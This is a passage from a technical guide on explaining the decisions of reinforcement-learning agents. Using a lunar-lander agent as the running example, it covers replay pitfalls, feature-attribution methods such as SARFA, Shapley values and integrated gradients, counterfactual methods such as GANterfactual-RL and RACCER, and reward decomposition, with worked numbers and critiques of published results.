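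Two quick checks catch many of these errors. The first compares the average return of the recorded descents with the agent's average return at the end of training. A drop from 240 to 90, for example, probably means that something between the simulator and the network has changed. The second passes the logged observations through the tool's own connection to the agent and compares the resulting actions with the logged ones. If the recorder and the tool both use the most probable action, the actions should always match. Matching actions don't rule out an error, however, because a recorder and a tool that omit the same preprocessing step will also produce identical actions.

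**Missing normalisation.** Many agents train on observations that a wrapper has rescaled with a running mean μ and variance σ². Stable Baselines' *Source code for stable_baselines.common.vec_env.vec_normalize*, from the predecessor of Stable-Baselines3, computes

$$x' = \text{clip}\left(\frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}},\, -c,\, c\right)$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero and *c* limits extreme values. Suppose that the lander's vertical velocity had a mean of −0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.20 in training. The network should receive a reading of −0.80 as −2.0. If the tool submits the raw −0.80, the network responds as it would to a true reading of −0.56. The craft is falling at 6.0 units per second, and the explanation concerns a fall at 4.2.

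Stable-Baselines3 saves normalisation statistics in a separate file, which is easy to leave behind. According to its documentation, users should stop updating the statistics at test time. A user of CleanRL, another collection of training code, reported on GitHub that a reloaded agent performed worse than it had in training. The returns matched after the user retrained the agent and reused the learned normalisation. Normalising twice may be just as harmful. In an issue reposted on Lightrun, a simulated four-legged robot averaged about 726 points in training but 355 in testing, possibly because the test code wrapped the environment in a new normaliser and then in the saved one.

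Stable-Baselines3 scales images inside the policy by default, so a gradient tool attached to a later layer has to repeat that scaling.

An explanation can be misleading if the tool leaves out earlier frames or memory that the agent uses. For example, an agent that receives four stacked frames can tell which way a ball is moving. If a tool submits only one frame, the program will usually stop with an input-shape error. Copying the frame four times lets the program run, but every object then appears to stand still, and the explanation may indicate that motion is unimportant to the agent.

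Errors are harder to notice with recurrent policies, which carry an internal memory from step to step. `predict` returns the memory along with the action, and the caller has to pass it back at the next step. If the code discards it, the agent treats every step as the start of an episode. In an older version of RLlib, the *agent collector* fills the missing history before an episode with zeros, which is correct at the first step but wrong later in the episode. With this error, the agent's output typically matches the log well early in each episode and less well later.

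**Sampled and greedy actions.** A PPO policy can sample an action from its probabilities or take the most probable one (the greedy choice). Stable-Baselines3's examples use both, depending on the `deterministic` setting. Suppose the lander's policy gives the main engine 70%, the right engine 20%, the left engine 7% and no engine 3%. In such states, sampled actions will match the greedy choice only 70% of the time, and two sampled runs will match each other about 54% of the time. A user may then look for a reason why the agent fired the left engine, when the policy favoured the main engine and the left one was sampled by chance. Saving the probabilities with each action lets users identify these cases.

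A recorder that runs several environments in parallel can blur the boundaries between episodes if it doesn't account for when each environment resets. Gymnasium 1.0 moved the automatic reset from the last step of an episode to the step after it, and version 1.1 supports both arrangements. A recorder written for the wrong one can log a lander's crash and its return to the top of the screen as a single transition. In Atari games, according to Stable-Baselines3, a reset after a lost life may continue the same game, so a recording that seems to start a new game may not.

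If a tool restores the bikes in the bike-sharing simulation but not the random-number generator, each alternative action is tested against different random demand, and a difference that looks like the effect of an action may be luck. The effect of luck can be large because the reward subtracts 100 points for each bike short and only 0.01 for each bike moved, so one more missing bike lowers the reward as much as moving 10,000 bikes. To test for this problem, one can restore the same state twice and take the same actions; any difference in the outcome means that the restoration is incomplete. Restoring the generator makes the comparison repeatable, but it still covers only one possible future, so estimating the expected return requires averaging over many seeds.

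## Explaining one action by the input features behind it

A tool that can query the lander's policy can score how much each of the eight inputs contributed to the decision to fire the main engine. Several feature-attribution methods do this, and they can give different scores for the same decision. The scores also depend on settings that users easily overlook, such as which of the network's outputs the method explains.

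### Changing one input at a time

The most direct method changes one part of the input and measures how far the output moves. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, did this for agents that play Atari games. They blur a small patch of the current frame, so that the network can no longer tell exactly where the ball is, for instance. If *I* is the original frame and *I′* the blurred one, the patch's scores for the policy and the value function are

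$$S_{\pi} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u(I) - u(I') \rVert^2 \qquad S_{V} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(V(I) - V(I')\right)^2$$

where *u* is the vector of logits, the raw scores (one per action) that the policy converts into probabilities. Logits gave sharper maps than the probabilities did. Greydanus and colleagues centred a patch on every fifth pixel in each direction, so an 80-by-80 frame takes 256 extra runs of the network.

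To check the maps, they built agents with a known flaw. They trained networks to imitate an expert player and coded the expert's most probable action into a few pixels at the top of the screen. Control agents saw random values in those pixels. The team could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games. Thirty-one students then judged which of two *Breakout* agents had the more robust strategy. The share who chose the control agent rose from 35.5% after plain videos to 58.1% after videos with saliency maps. Every student saw the plain videos first, so a second viewing may account for some of the increase.

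The maps also helped the team find a fault in a reward. An agent that played *Ms. Pac-Man* badly was not tracking the ghosts, and the reward included no penalty for being caught by one.

Squaring the difference removes its sign, so a patch with a high score may have counted for or against the action. The policy score also adds up changes in all the logits, including those of actions the agent didn't take.

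### Separating the chosen action from the others

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) uses a chess position to illustrate the problem. White makes a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. Removing White's queen changes the value of every move by roughly the same amount, so earlier methods marked White's queen as important, although it plays no part in the trap.

Their method, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), needs a Q-value for every action. For a chosen action *â*, a state *s* and a perturbed state *s′*, it computes

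$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}} \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}} \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

Δp measures specificity, meaning how much the chosen action loses relative to the others. The divergence D_KL measures how much the perturbation changes the remaining actions relative to one another. When that change is large, K shrinks and the score falls, so SARFA discounts features that mainly affect other actions. Puri and colleagues call this criterion relevance.

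Suppose a DQN lander's rescaled Q-values are 0 for no engine, 1 for the left engine, 3 for the main engine and 2 for the right engine. The table gives the scores for three features that affect these values differently.

| Effect of changing the feature | Fall in the main engine's Q | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four Q-values fall by 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the main engine's Q falls by 2 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
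| Only the left engine's Q rises by 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.34 |

An older method by Iyer and colleagues uses the fall in the chosen action's Q-value as the score, so unlike SARFA, it cannot distinguish the first two rows. In the last row, though, SARFA's relevance term, K, only lowers the score from 0.37 to 0.34. The harmonic mean of two very unequal numbers is close to twice the smaller one, so K has little effect unless it is about as small as Δp.

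Rescaling the Q-values also affects the score. Lander returns run to hundreds of points, and a softmax over two actions turns a 10-point lead in Q-value into a probability of 99.995%. A perturbation that halves this lead gives a Δp of only 0.007, but 0.11 if the user first divides the Q-values by 10. For a PPO agent, the logits could replace the Q-values it lacks, but the score would then describe the policy's preferences, not its expected returns.

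Puri and colleagues gave forty chess players fifteen puzzles each, with or without a map of the important pieces. The players solved 72% with SARFA's maps, 57% with no map, and 41% and 25% with maps from the two older methods. The paper's text describes the maps that led to the 25% result as slightly better than no map, which contradicts its table. A map that marks the right pieces hints at the solution, so these results show that SARFA finds pieces that matter in chess. They are weaker evidence that those pieces determined the program's choice.

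### Sharing credit between inputs that act together

When inputs interact, changing one at a time gives effects that don't add up to the total. For example, we might explain the main engine's lead over doing nothing by the lander's tilt and falling speed alone. Suppose the lead is 0 when neither feature is known, 2 with only the tilt, 1 with only the speed, and 5 with both. Removing the tilt from the full set lowers the lead by 4, and removing the speed lowers it by 3. These drops add up to 7 rather than 5 because both include the features' joint effect of 2.

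Shapley values avoid this by adding the features in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes.

| Order | Added by tilt | Added by speed |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt first | 2 | 3 |
| Speed first | 4 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3 | 2 |

For any set of features *F*, with *v*(*C*) for the output when only the features in the subset *C* are known, the value for feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

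Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four conditions. They add up to the whole change in output, features with identical effects get identical scores, a feature that never changes the output gets zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two outputs are the same weighted sum of the scores for each output. Computing them exactly requires considering every subset of the features, which means 256 subsets for the lander's eight features but about 69 billion for 36.

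Integrated gradients reaches a consistent total more cheaply, provided the tool has access to the network. A plain gradient, taken only at the current state, can badly understate a decisive input. For example, suppose that the probability of firing climbs along an S-shaped curve from 2% when the craft hovers to 98% at its present speed, with the steep part halfway. At the present speed the curve is nearly flat, so the gradient is small even though the speed settled the matter. Integrated gradients instead adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline *x′* to the actual input *x*:

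$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

These scores sum to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*). In the example with two features, scale the tilt *t* and the speed *w* so that 0 is the baseline and 1 the current state. The function *f* = 2*t* + *w* + 2*tw* then reproduces the values 0, 2, 1 and 5. The plain gradients at the current state are 4 and 3, while the integrals are

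$$\int_0^1 (2 + 2\alpha)\,d\alpha = 3 \qquad \int_0^1 (1 + 2\alpha)\,d\alpha = 2$$

The result matches the Shapley values because this function is linear in each input separately. On a real network the two methods generally differ.

Greydanus and colleagues objected to gradient maps for a different reason. Moving an image in the direction of its gradient tends to produce something that no longer looks like a real game frame, which makes the map hard to interpret. Integrated gradients has a similar problem, because the states on the straight line between its baseline and the input may not occur in any descent.

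### Choices that change the scores

Users first have to decide which output to explain. Several researchers have explained the action itself, which makes sense for a continuous quantity such as engine thrust. However, the lander's actions are labels, which Gymnasium numbers 1 for the left engine, 2 for the main engine and 3 for the right engine. A method that averages a left burn and a right burn therefore gets 2, the number for the main engine.

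Explaining a Q-value avoids that problem but can mix up how good the situation is with how good the action is. Suppose that replacing the lander's fast fall with a gentle one raises the main engine's Q-value from 40 to 90 and the right engine's from 25 to 75. The falling speed gets a huge score when we explain the main engine's Q-value, but a score of zero when we explain the gap between the engines, which stays at 15. Someone who wants to know why the agent chose one engine over the other should explain the gap. With Shapley values this takes no extra work, because each feature's score for the gap is the difference between its scores for the two engines.

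The user must also choose a baseline value to stand for a missing feature. Zero is a common default, but for the lander a row of zeros describes a level, motionless craft at pad height with neither leg touching the ground. An average can also describe an unusual state, since left and right tilts average to an upright craft even if upright craft are rare. In the example above, moving the speed's baseline from 0 to 0.5, halfway to its current value, changes the Shapley value for tilt from 3 to 3.5 and for speed from 2 to 1, although the network and its decision stay the same. A user could also train an agent to recognise a special "missing" code, but Beechey and colleagues point out that an agent without such training can't be expected to treat the code as missing information.

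When features are correlated, the two ways of filling in unknown features both have drawbacks. A marginal method uses values from other recorded states, whatever the known features are. It may therefore combine a height of 4 units with a leg touching the ground, and the network's output for such a state means little. A conditional method avoids impossible combinations by drawing only on states that agree with the known features, but it can give credit to an input that the network ignores. For example, if height and speed always fall together in the recorded descents, the speed can be inferred from the height, so height gets a non-zero score even if the policy uses only speed.

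Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional approach for most purposes. But an engineer who suspects the agent ignores its height sensor has good reason to prefer the marginal approach, which gives an unused input exactly zero. The conditional approach is also harder to apply to the lander, because two descents almost never share the same continuous readings, so someone has to model which states count as similar.

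### Explaining an action, a prediction or a result

Researchers have applied SHAP to policies in some studies and to value functions in others. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argue that neither use shows how much a feature contributes to the agent's performance. Their framework is called SVERL, for Shapley values for explaining reinforcement learning. It keeps the Shapley formula and changes *v*(*C*) according to what the user wants to explain:

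$$\begin{aligned}
\text{behaviour:}\quad & v(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(a \mid S) \mid S_C = s_C\bigr] \\
\text{prediction:}\quad & v(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat V(S) \mid S_C = s_C\bigr] \\
\text{outcome:}\quad & v(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\bigl[G_t \mid S_t = s\bigr]
\end{aligned}$$

The first two average the policy's or value function's output over visited states that share the known features. In the third, μ is a modified policy that uses only the features in *C* in state *s* and follows the original policy everywhere else. Computing the third requires running the modified policy or learning its value, because an agent without access to a feature may act differently and receive less reward.

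The 2025 version of the framework puts numbers on the car that follows road signs. Each action costs 1 point and reaching the destination adds 10. At the first junction both turns lead there by equally long routes, while at the second a wrong turn takes the car off the map and ends the run. The direction on the sign gets these scores:

| What the score explains | First junction | Second junction |
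|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn taken | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Predicted return | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Expected return actually earned | 0 | +2.5 |

At the first junction, the sign lowers the predicted return from an average of 8.5 to 8 because it shows that the car still has far to go. Hiding the sign there would not change the car's actual return. At the second junction, a car that couldn't read the direction or the distance would turn the wrong way half the time, and its expected return would drop from 9 to 4. Each feature is credited with half of that difference, since either one is enough to identify the right turn.

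The contrast is even sharper in noughts and crosses. An optimal agent facing a perfect opponent always draws, so its value function is zero everywhere and no square gets any credit for the prediction, even when the opponent is one move from winning and the agent has to block. In that position, the outcome version gives the highest scores to the opponent's two marks.

Scores for behaviour can mislead someone who reads them as scores for performance. In one of the 2023 grid puzzles, the horizontal coordinate contributed more than the vertical one to the probability of the best move, yet both contributed equally to performance. Knowing only the horizontal coordinate also made the worst move more likely. Even careful readers can misinterpret the scores. Beechey and colleagues later found that, when discussing a taxi task in the 2023 paper, they had swapped two coordinates and given a plausible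 explanation for the swapped numbers.

The outcome version is awkward to apply to the lander. The agent decides many times a second, and the same eight numbers hardly ever recur exactly, so hiding a feature in one state affects one brief decision and probably changes the return very little. The 2023 paper also defines a global version that hides the feature in every state. That would show how well the craft lands without its tilt reading, but it would not explain a particular engine burn.

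A sequel tackles the cost. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, introduce FastSVERL, which replaces the exact sums with trained networks. One network learns the policy's average output when some inputs are hidden:

$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,a,C}\,\bigl|\pi(a \mid s) - \hat\pi(a \mid s, C; \beta)\bigr|^2$$

The loss cannot reach zero, because states that look the same when some inputs are hidden can have different action probabilities. The network minimizes the loss by predicting the mean of those probabilities, which is the *v*(*C*) that the Shapley formula uses. A second network learns to output the Shapley values, so each new explanation takes a single pass.

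Beechey and Şimşek tested this on a DQN agent in a small version of the code-breaking game *Mastermind*, with 8 features and 53 states, where they could compute exact values. The mean squared error fell below 0.01. For an action probability, that means a typical error of up to 0.1, which could still be larger than a small contribution. With 36 features and at least 280 billion states, training took about as many updates as with 24 features, but exact values could not be computed, so the accuracy of the explanations is unknown. In the small game, replacing the first network with single sampled states halved the training time.

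FastSVERL's code is public. The experiments cover only discrete actions. Beechey and Şimşek call continuous states like the lander's a key challenge, since recorded experience covers them sparsely. They have not yet tested the explanations on users.

### Software for feature scores

| Software | What it works with | What it provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Any function of the inputs | Shapley estimates | Conditional treatment of correlated features; effects on the return |
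| Captum | PyTorch networks | Gradients, integrated gradients, perturbation and Shapley sampling | Gradient scores for agents whose network is inaccessible; effects on the return |
| SafeRL-Lite | DQN agents in Gym environments | SHAP and plain gradients for Q-values | Policy-gradient agents such as PPO; continuous actions; integrated gradients |
| explainable-rl | Its own Q-learning, SARSA and temporal-difference learners | SHAP and partial dependence | DQN and PPO; environments other than pricing |

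The lander's owner could give SHAP a function that returns the main engine's logit minus the right engine's, so that the scores explain the gap between the two. With 100 recorded observations for comparison, trying all 256 subsets of the eight features takes 25,600 policy evaluations per decision, which is feasible for a small network. The scores depend on whether those observations came from the trained agent or from an early, poorly trained version of it, which SHAP cannot detect. According to Beechey and colleagues in 2023, SHAP's approximations all treat the features as independent.

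Captum's perturbation and Shapley-sampling methods only run the network forwards, but its gradient-based methods need differentiable outputs. To use the gradient-based methods, the user has to connect Captum to the logits or Q-values, because picking the largest one leaves no useful gradient. Integrated gradients also needs a target action and a baseline. The two leg-contact flags need some care with this method, because the path from 0 to 1 passes through states in which a leg is half in contact.

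SafeRL-Lite, by Mishra and colleagues, saves users this setup if they have a DQN agent, but it also fixes the output to be explained as the Q-value of a single action. A feature that raises or lowers every action's value can therefore get a high score without having affected which action the agent chose. The library also includes a safety wrapper that can replace the agent's action if that action breaks a constraint. When that happens, a score for the agent's original choice doesn't explain the action the system took.

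Mishra and colleagues demonstrate the library on CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, with a limit on the cart's speed. Pole angle has the highest average SHAP value (0.416), followed by pole velocity (0.312), cart velocity (0.192) and cart position (0.065). They take this ranking as confirmation, because balancing a pole depends on its angle. But their plots label feature 0 as the pole angle, whereas in the standard environment feature 0 is the cart's position and the angle is feature 2. Unless the library reorders the inputs, the plots attribute the cart position's score to the pole angle. Mishra and colleagues didn't test the scores in any other way, for example by hiding the top-ranked input and checking whether the agent's choices change.

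The explainable-rl package is narrower still. The documentation of Explainable RL lists three environments, all for strategic pricing, and two explanation modules, one for SHAP values and one for partial dependence. A partial-dependence plot sets one feature to each of a range of values in turn and shows the average output over many recorded states:

$$PD_i(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f\bigl(z,\, s^{(n)}_{-i}\bigr)$$

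where *s*₋ᵢ stands for the other features of a recorded state. For the lander, such a plot could show the average probability of a main-engine burn at every falling speed. This is a global explanation, and it has the same weakness as the marginal approach, since it combines each speed with heights and tilts that may never accompany it. Averaging can also hide opposite effects. If a rightward drift makes the left engine more likely when the craft leans one way and less likely when it leans the other, the curve may come out flat. To get this plot for a DQN or PPO lander, the owner would have to write the connection to the package or simply compute the average from the recorded descents.

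## Explaining why the agent chose one action over another

Feature scores show how much the lander's tilt and falling speed counted towards the main-engine burn, but not what would have made the agent fire the right engine instead, or what it expected to lose by doing so. A counterfactual state shows what would have changed the choice by presenting a similar situation in which the agent does fire the right engine. Reward decomposition splits each engine's expected return into parts such as fuel and landing, so a user can compare what the agent expected from each choice. A user may well need both methods, because a counterfactual might show that the agent switches engines once the tilt passes 0.42 radians without showing whether switching at 0.30 would have been a mistake.

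### Translating a state until the action changes

Few methods generate counterfactual states for reinforcement learning. Gajcin and Dusparic credit the first to Olson and colleagues, whose *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) covers agents that play Atari games. That method needs extensive access to the agent's network. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) needs only recorded states and the action the agent chose in each. In one example, a Pacman agent takes a detour to a pill. In the counterfactual state, the ghost is gone and the agent takes the short route, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost and had not simply missed the shorter path.

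The method sorts recorded states into groups, or domains, by the agent's action:

$$A_i = \{s \in S \mid \pi(s) = a_i\}$$

The lander would have four groups. Explaining why the agent did not fire the right engine then means translating a state from the "main engine" group into the "right engine" group, much as image software can turn a photographed horse into a zebra and leave the background alone. Two networks learn to do this together. A generator *G* takes a state *s* and a target action *a′* and outputs an altered state. A discriminator judges whether a state is recorded or generated, and guesses which action the agent would take in it. The generator minimises

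$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \lambda_{cls}\,\mathcal{L}_{cls} + \lambda_{rec}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert s - G(G(s,a'),a)\rVert_1$$

The first term rewards states that pass for recorded ones, and the second rewards states that the discriminator assigns to the target action. The third translates the altered state back to the original action *a* and penalises any difference between the result and *s*, which discourages needless changes.

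In this training, the generator learns from the discriminator's prediction of the agent's action without querying the agent, so users have to check each result against the policy. When Huber and colleagues did so, the agents took the target action in 46% to 70% of cases, compared with 17% to 28% for the older method. For this check, they gave the agents four copies of one generated frame instead of four successive frames, so the input showed no motion.

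The recorded states also need preparation. A trained agent tends to repeat a few routes and favour some actions, so Huber and colleagues made it act at random 20% of the time to reach more varied states. They discarded the random actions, removed duplicate states and evened out the number of states per action. Without these steps, the success rate for one Pacman agent fell from 59% to 45%. The lander's owner would have the same problem with rollouts in which the agent always takes its most probable action.

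Huber and colleagues also tested the explanations on people, who tried to identify what each of three Pacman agents was pursuing. The 23 participants who saw the new counterfactuals averaged 1.65 correct answers, and the 30 who saw only the original states averaged 0.8. The counterfactuals did not help participants choose the right agent for a given goal. The gain may also be somewhat inflated, because the team excluded people who never looked at a counterfactual, and this exclusion could not apply to the comparison group, which had none to look at.

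### Searching the simulator for a reachable state

A generated state can look similar to the original and still be out of reach, as an upright lander at the same height and speed might be. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, therefore search for a sequence of actions *A* that leads from the current state *x* to a state *x′* in which the agent chooses the target action *a′*. The name stands for reachable and certain counterfactual explanations. The search scores each sequence on three objectives, all of which are better when smaller:

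$$\begin{aligned}
\text{reachability:}\quad & R = \text{number of actions in } A \\
\text{fidelity:}\quad & F = 1 - \prod_{i} \operatorname{softmax}\bigl(Q(x_i,\cdot)\bigr)[a_i] \\
\text{stochastic uncertainty:}\quad & S = 1 - P\bigl[\pi(x') = a'\bigr]
\end{aligned}$$

Reachability, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, favours short paths. Fidelity favours paths that the agent would probably take itself, since a route through a manoeuvre it never performs would misrepresent its behaviour. (Elsewhere in explanation research, fidelity means how closely an explanation matches what drives the policy.) The last objective, whose complement Gajcin and Dusparic call stochastic certainty, accounts for the possibility that the environment changes by chance before the agent reaches *x′*, so that the agent no longer chooses *a′* there.

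The fidelity and reachability objectives overlap because both penalise longer paths. If the agent would take each action on a path with 90% probability, the fidelity score is 0.27 for three actions and 0.65 for ten. Like SARFA's scores, fidelity depends on the scale of the Q-values. For a PPO agent, the action probabilities could replace the softmax.

The original version, now called RACCER-HTS, uses a heuristic tree search in which the root is the current state and each branch is an action. In each of 300 rounds, the search walks down the tree, balancing branches that have scored well against branches it has rarely tried. It then adds the states that follow from every available action and scores each by a weighted sum of the three objectives. To estimate the uncertainty, it replays the sequence ten times and counts how often the agent ends up choosing *a′*. Finally, it returns the best-scoring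 state in which the agent chooses *a′*.

In two small grid worlds, the agent took the target action in every state that RACCER returned, compared with 58% and 46% of the states from GANterfactual-RL. But RACCER found a counterfactual in only 75% and 81% of cases, while GANterfactual-RL always returns a state. Most of RACCER's failures involved actions that a well-trained agent would never take: 80 of 123 in one world and 72 of 77 in the other. A user who gets no answer for the lander cannot tell whether the agent would never fire the right engine in any nearby state or whether the search missed one.

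RACCER's much better scores on its own three objectives are less informative, because Gajcin and Dusparic gave the worst possible score to any generated state that did not appear in a search tree 20 actions deep. GANterfactual-RL was also at a disadvantage on grids because it was designed for images. In a user study with 121 people, those who saw RACCER's explanations predicted the agents' actions slightly better (76% correct against 71%), but were no better at choosing between two agents.

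Two newer variants replace the tree with NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that improves a population of candidate action sequences over many generations. RACCER-Advance starts from the present state and looks for future actions that lead to a different decision. RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and looks for different actions that would have changed the present decision. For the lander, Advance might return a state fifteen frames later in which the craft is lower, slower and more tilted, and the agent fires the right engine. The owner learns from this when the main-engine burn would end, which is not quite what they asked. Rewind comes closer to the original question because it can show which earlier manoeuvre would have led the agent to fire the right engine now, provided that the tool can restore the earlier state.

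### Four methods on one bike-sharing task

The EARL library provides GANterfactual-RL and the three RACCER variants through one interface. Gajcin and colleagues also adapted GANterfactual-RL to agents that receive lists of numbers, so it could in principle work on the lander. They compared the methods on a PPO agent in the bike-sharing simulation, which has five stations and 38 features. From the 306 states in their recording, they chose 100 in which the best and worst actions differed greatly.

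| | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER-HTS | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States explained | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Training beforehand | about 50,000 s | none | none | none |
| Time per explanation | under 0.001 s | 191.2 s | 34.82 s | 70.66 s |
| Plausible results | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Features changed | 69% | 31% | 57% | 59% |

Training a generator saves time only if the user wants many explanations. Against RACCER-Advance, the break-even point is

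$$\frac{50{,}000}{34.82} \approx 1{,}440 \text{ explanations}$$

It is about 710 against RACCER-Rewind and 260 against the tree search. The paper's text gives the training time as around 16 hours, although 50,000 seconds is just under 14. At 16 hours, the first figure rises to about 1,650. RACCER-Advance needs less than an hour for the 100 test states. The generator still suits an operator who needs an immediate answer, since half a minute is a long wait during a live decision. But its groups of states depend on the agent's choices, so any change to the policy requires retraining the generator.

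These times may not carry over to the lander. The bike agent has 250 possible actions, so a tree search that tries every action in each of 300 rounds can add up to 75,000 states. RACCER-Advance, with 24 generations of 100 sequences, considers about 2,400 candidates, which probably explains much of the speed difference. With the lander's four actions, the tree search would add only 1,200 states and might well be faster than RACCER-Advance.

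The plausibility scores reflect three capacity rules, including one that no station can hold more bikes than it has room for. RACCER's states come from the simulator, so they obey these rules automatically. GANterfactual-RL broke at least one rule in 18% of its results, but a user could catch those results with a simple filter.

A plausible explanation can still be hard to read. Even the tree search, which changed the fewest features, altered about 12 of the 38, so a reader would have to work out which of those changes mattered. GANterfactual-RL altered about 26. The methods were nearly equal on the overall size of the changes. RACCER has a slight lead on that measure in the paper's text, but GANterfactual-RL scores highest in the table.

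In calculating the 99% success rate, Gajcin and colleagues accepted any change of action, so a state in which the agent sends four bikes instead of five counts as a counterfactual. The rate therefore does not measure how often the methods can explain why the agent rejected a particular alternative, a task at which RACCER often failed in the grid worlds. The comparison covered one environment and one policy, used measures that the library's own developers chose, and involved no users.

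### Splitting the expected return by kind of reward

None of these methods shows whether the rejected action would have been worse. A DQN's Q-values do, but only as a total. Suppose firing the main engine, compared with firing nothing, gains 5 points on landing and loses 2 for fuel. The Q-values of the two actions differ by 3, but they don't show the gain and the loss separately.

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep the parts separate. They divide the reward into types *c* and give the agent a Q-function for each, so that

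$$R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a) \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

The explanation for preferring action *a*₁ to *a*₂ is the list of differences

$$\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

In the example, Δ is +5 for landing and −2 for fuel. With many reward types, the list becomes long, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the reasons needed to justify the choice. The table compares the main engine with the right engine, using invented values.

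| Reward type | Main engine minus right engine |
|---|---|
| Avoiding a crash | +6 |
| Lower speed | +4 |
| Distance to the pad | +1 |
| Fuel | −1 |
| Tilt | −7 |
| Total | +3 |

The disadvantages add up to 8. The explanation includes the largest advantages until their sum exceeds 8, in this case avoiding a crash and lower speed (6 + 4 = 10). It then includes the fewest disadvantages that make both advantages necessary. The tilt is enough, because without the smaller advantage only 6 points remain, fewer than the tilt's 7. The shortened explanation, which omits fuel and distance, is that the agent accepts a worse tilt because the main engine slows the craft and helps it avoid a crash. The total is 3, as in the fuel-and-landing example, but the reasons are quite different.

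Training has to produce Q-functions that describe the same behaviour. In ordinary Q-learning, the agent updates its estimate by assuming that it will take the best action in the next state. An earlier method, called HRA, lets each reward type assume its own best next action, although the agent can take only one. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead choose the action with the highest total and use it for every type:

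$$a^{+} = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a') \qquad Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^{+})$$

The arrow means that training moves the estimate towards the value on the right. For agents that store Q in a table, this provably converges to the best policy and to correct values for each type. The proof does not extend to neural networks, but the DQN version came very close to the true values in a small grid world where those could be calculated.

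HRA can be misleading. In the same grid world, its agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. The separate Q-values showed that the agent expected to collect both the treasure and some gold elsewhere, even though its next actions would not include taking the gold.

Juozapaitis and colleagues also trained agents on Lunar Lander. They altered the simulator to report crashes, safe landings, main-engine fuel and side-engine fuel separately. They also split the shaping reward, a running score that guides the agent during descent, into angle, leg contact, distance to the pad and speed. Near the pad, the shaping rewards for speed and distance decided whether the agent fired the main engine, as they generally did elsewhere in the descent. The researchers had expected the risk of a crash to decide it. This matters to a developer who cares mainly about safe landings, because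 an agent that follows the shaping rewards may behave badly where those rewards are a poor guide.

The decomposition also exposed a training error that a single Q-value for each action would probably have hidden. HRA's lander had large positive Q-values for types of reward that can only be negative, such as the speed penalty. The team traced these to the optimiser, which produced small positive values early in training that later updates amplified.

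These experiments used agents that learn Q-functions. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* adds a similar separation to a broad class of actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy alongside a value function.

### Splitting it by time

Two actions can also have similar Q-values because one promises a small reward soon and the other a large one later. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate this with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With γ = 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. Their method, temporal reward decomposition, replaces each Q-value with a list of the discounted rewards the agent expects at each step:

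| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

The undiscounted rewards are equal, so the drone prefers the coins only because they arrive sooner.

For a horizon of *N* steps, the network outputs *N* + 1 numbers for each action, the last of which covers everything after the horizon. Towers and colleagues use the reward just received as the training target for the first number. The other targets come from the network's outputs for the next state, discounted and shifted one place. For long tasks, each number can cover several steps. For example, covering 400 steps of a lander task in groups of ten would take 40 numbers plus the final one for each action, or 164 outputs for the lander's four actions.

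Comparing the lists of expected future rewards for two actions can show that the choice hardly matters. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, waiting brought a similar reward to firing immediately, but slightly later, and the two lists then converged. Towers and colleagues infer that an agent that waits will probably fire a moment afterwards. The lists also allow feature attribution for the reward at a particular step. In *Breakout*, the ball mattered most for the next step's reward, while the bricks mattered more for the reward 40 steps ahead.

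*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri et al., 2025) extends this approach to outcomes other than reward. It describes how to learn the expected outcome at each future step, for the agent's preferred action and for worse ones. On the lander, such an outcome could be whether a leg is touching the ground, which is easier to picture than a number of points.

### Why a finished agent cannot supply the parts

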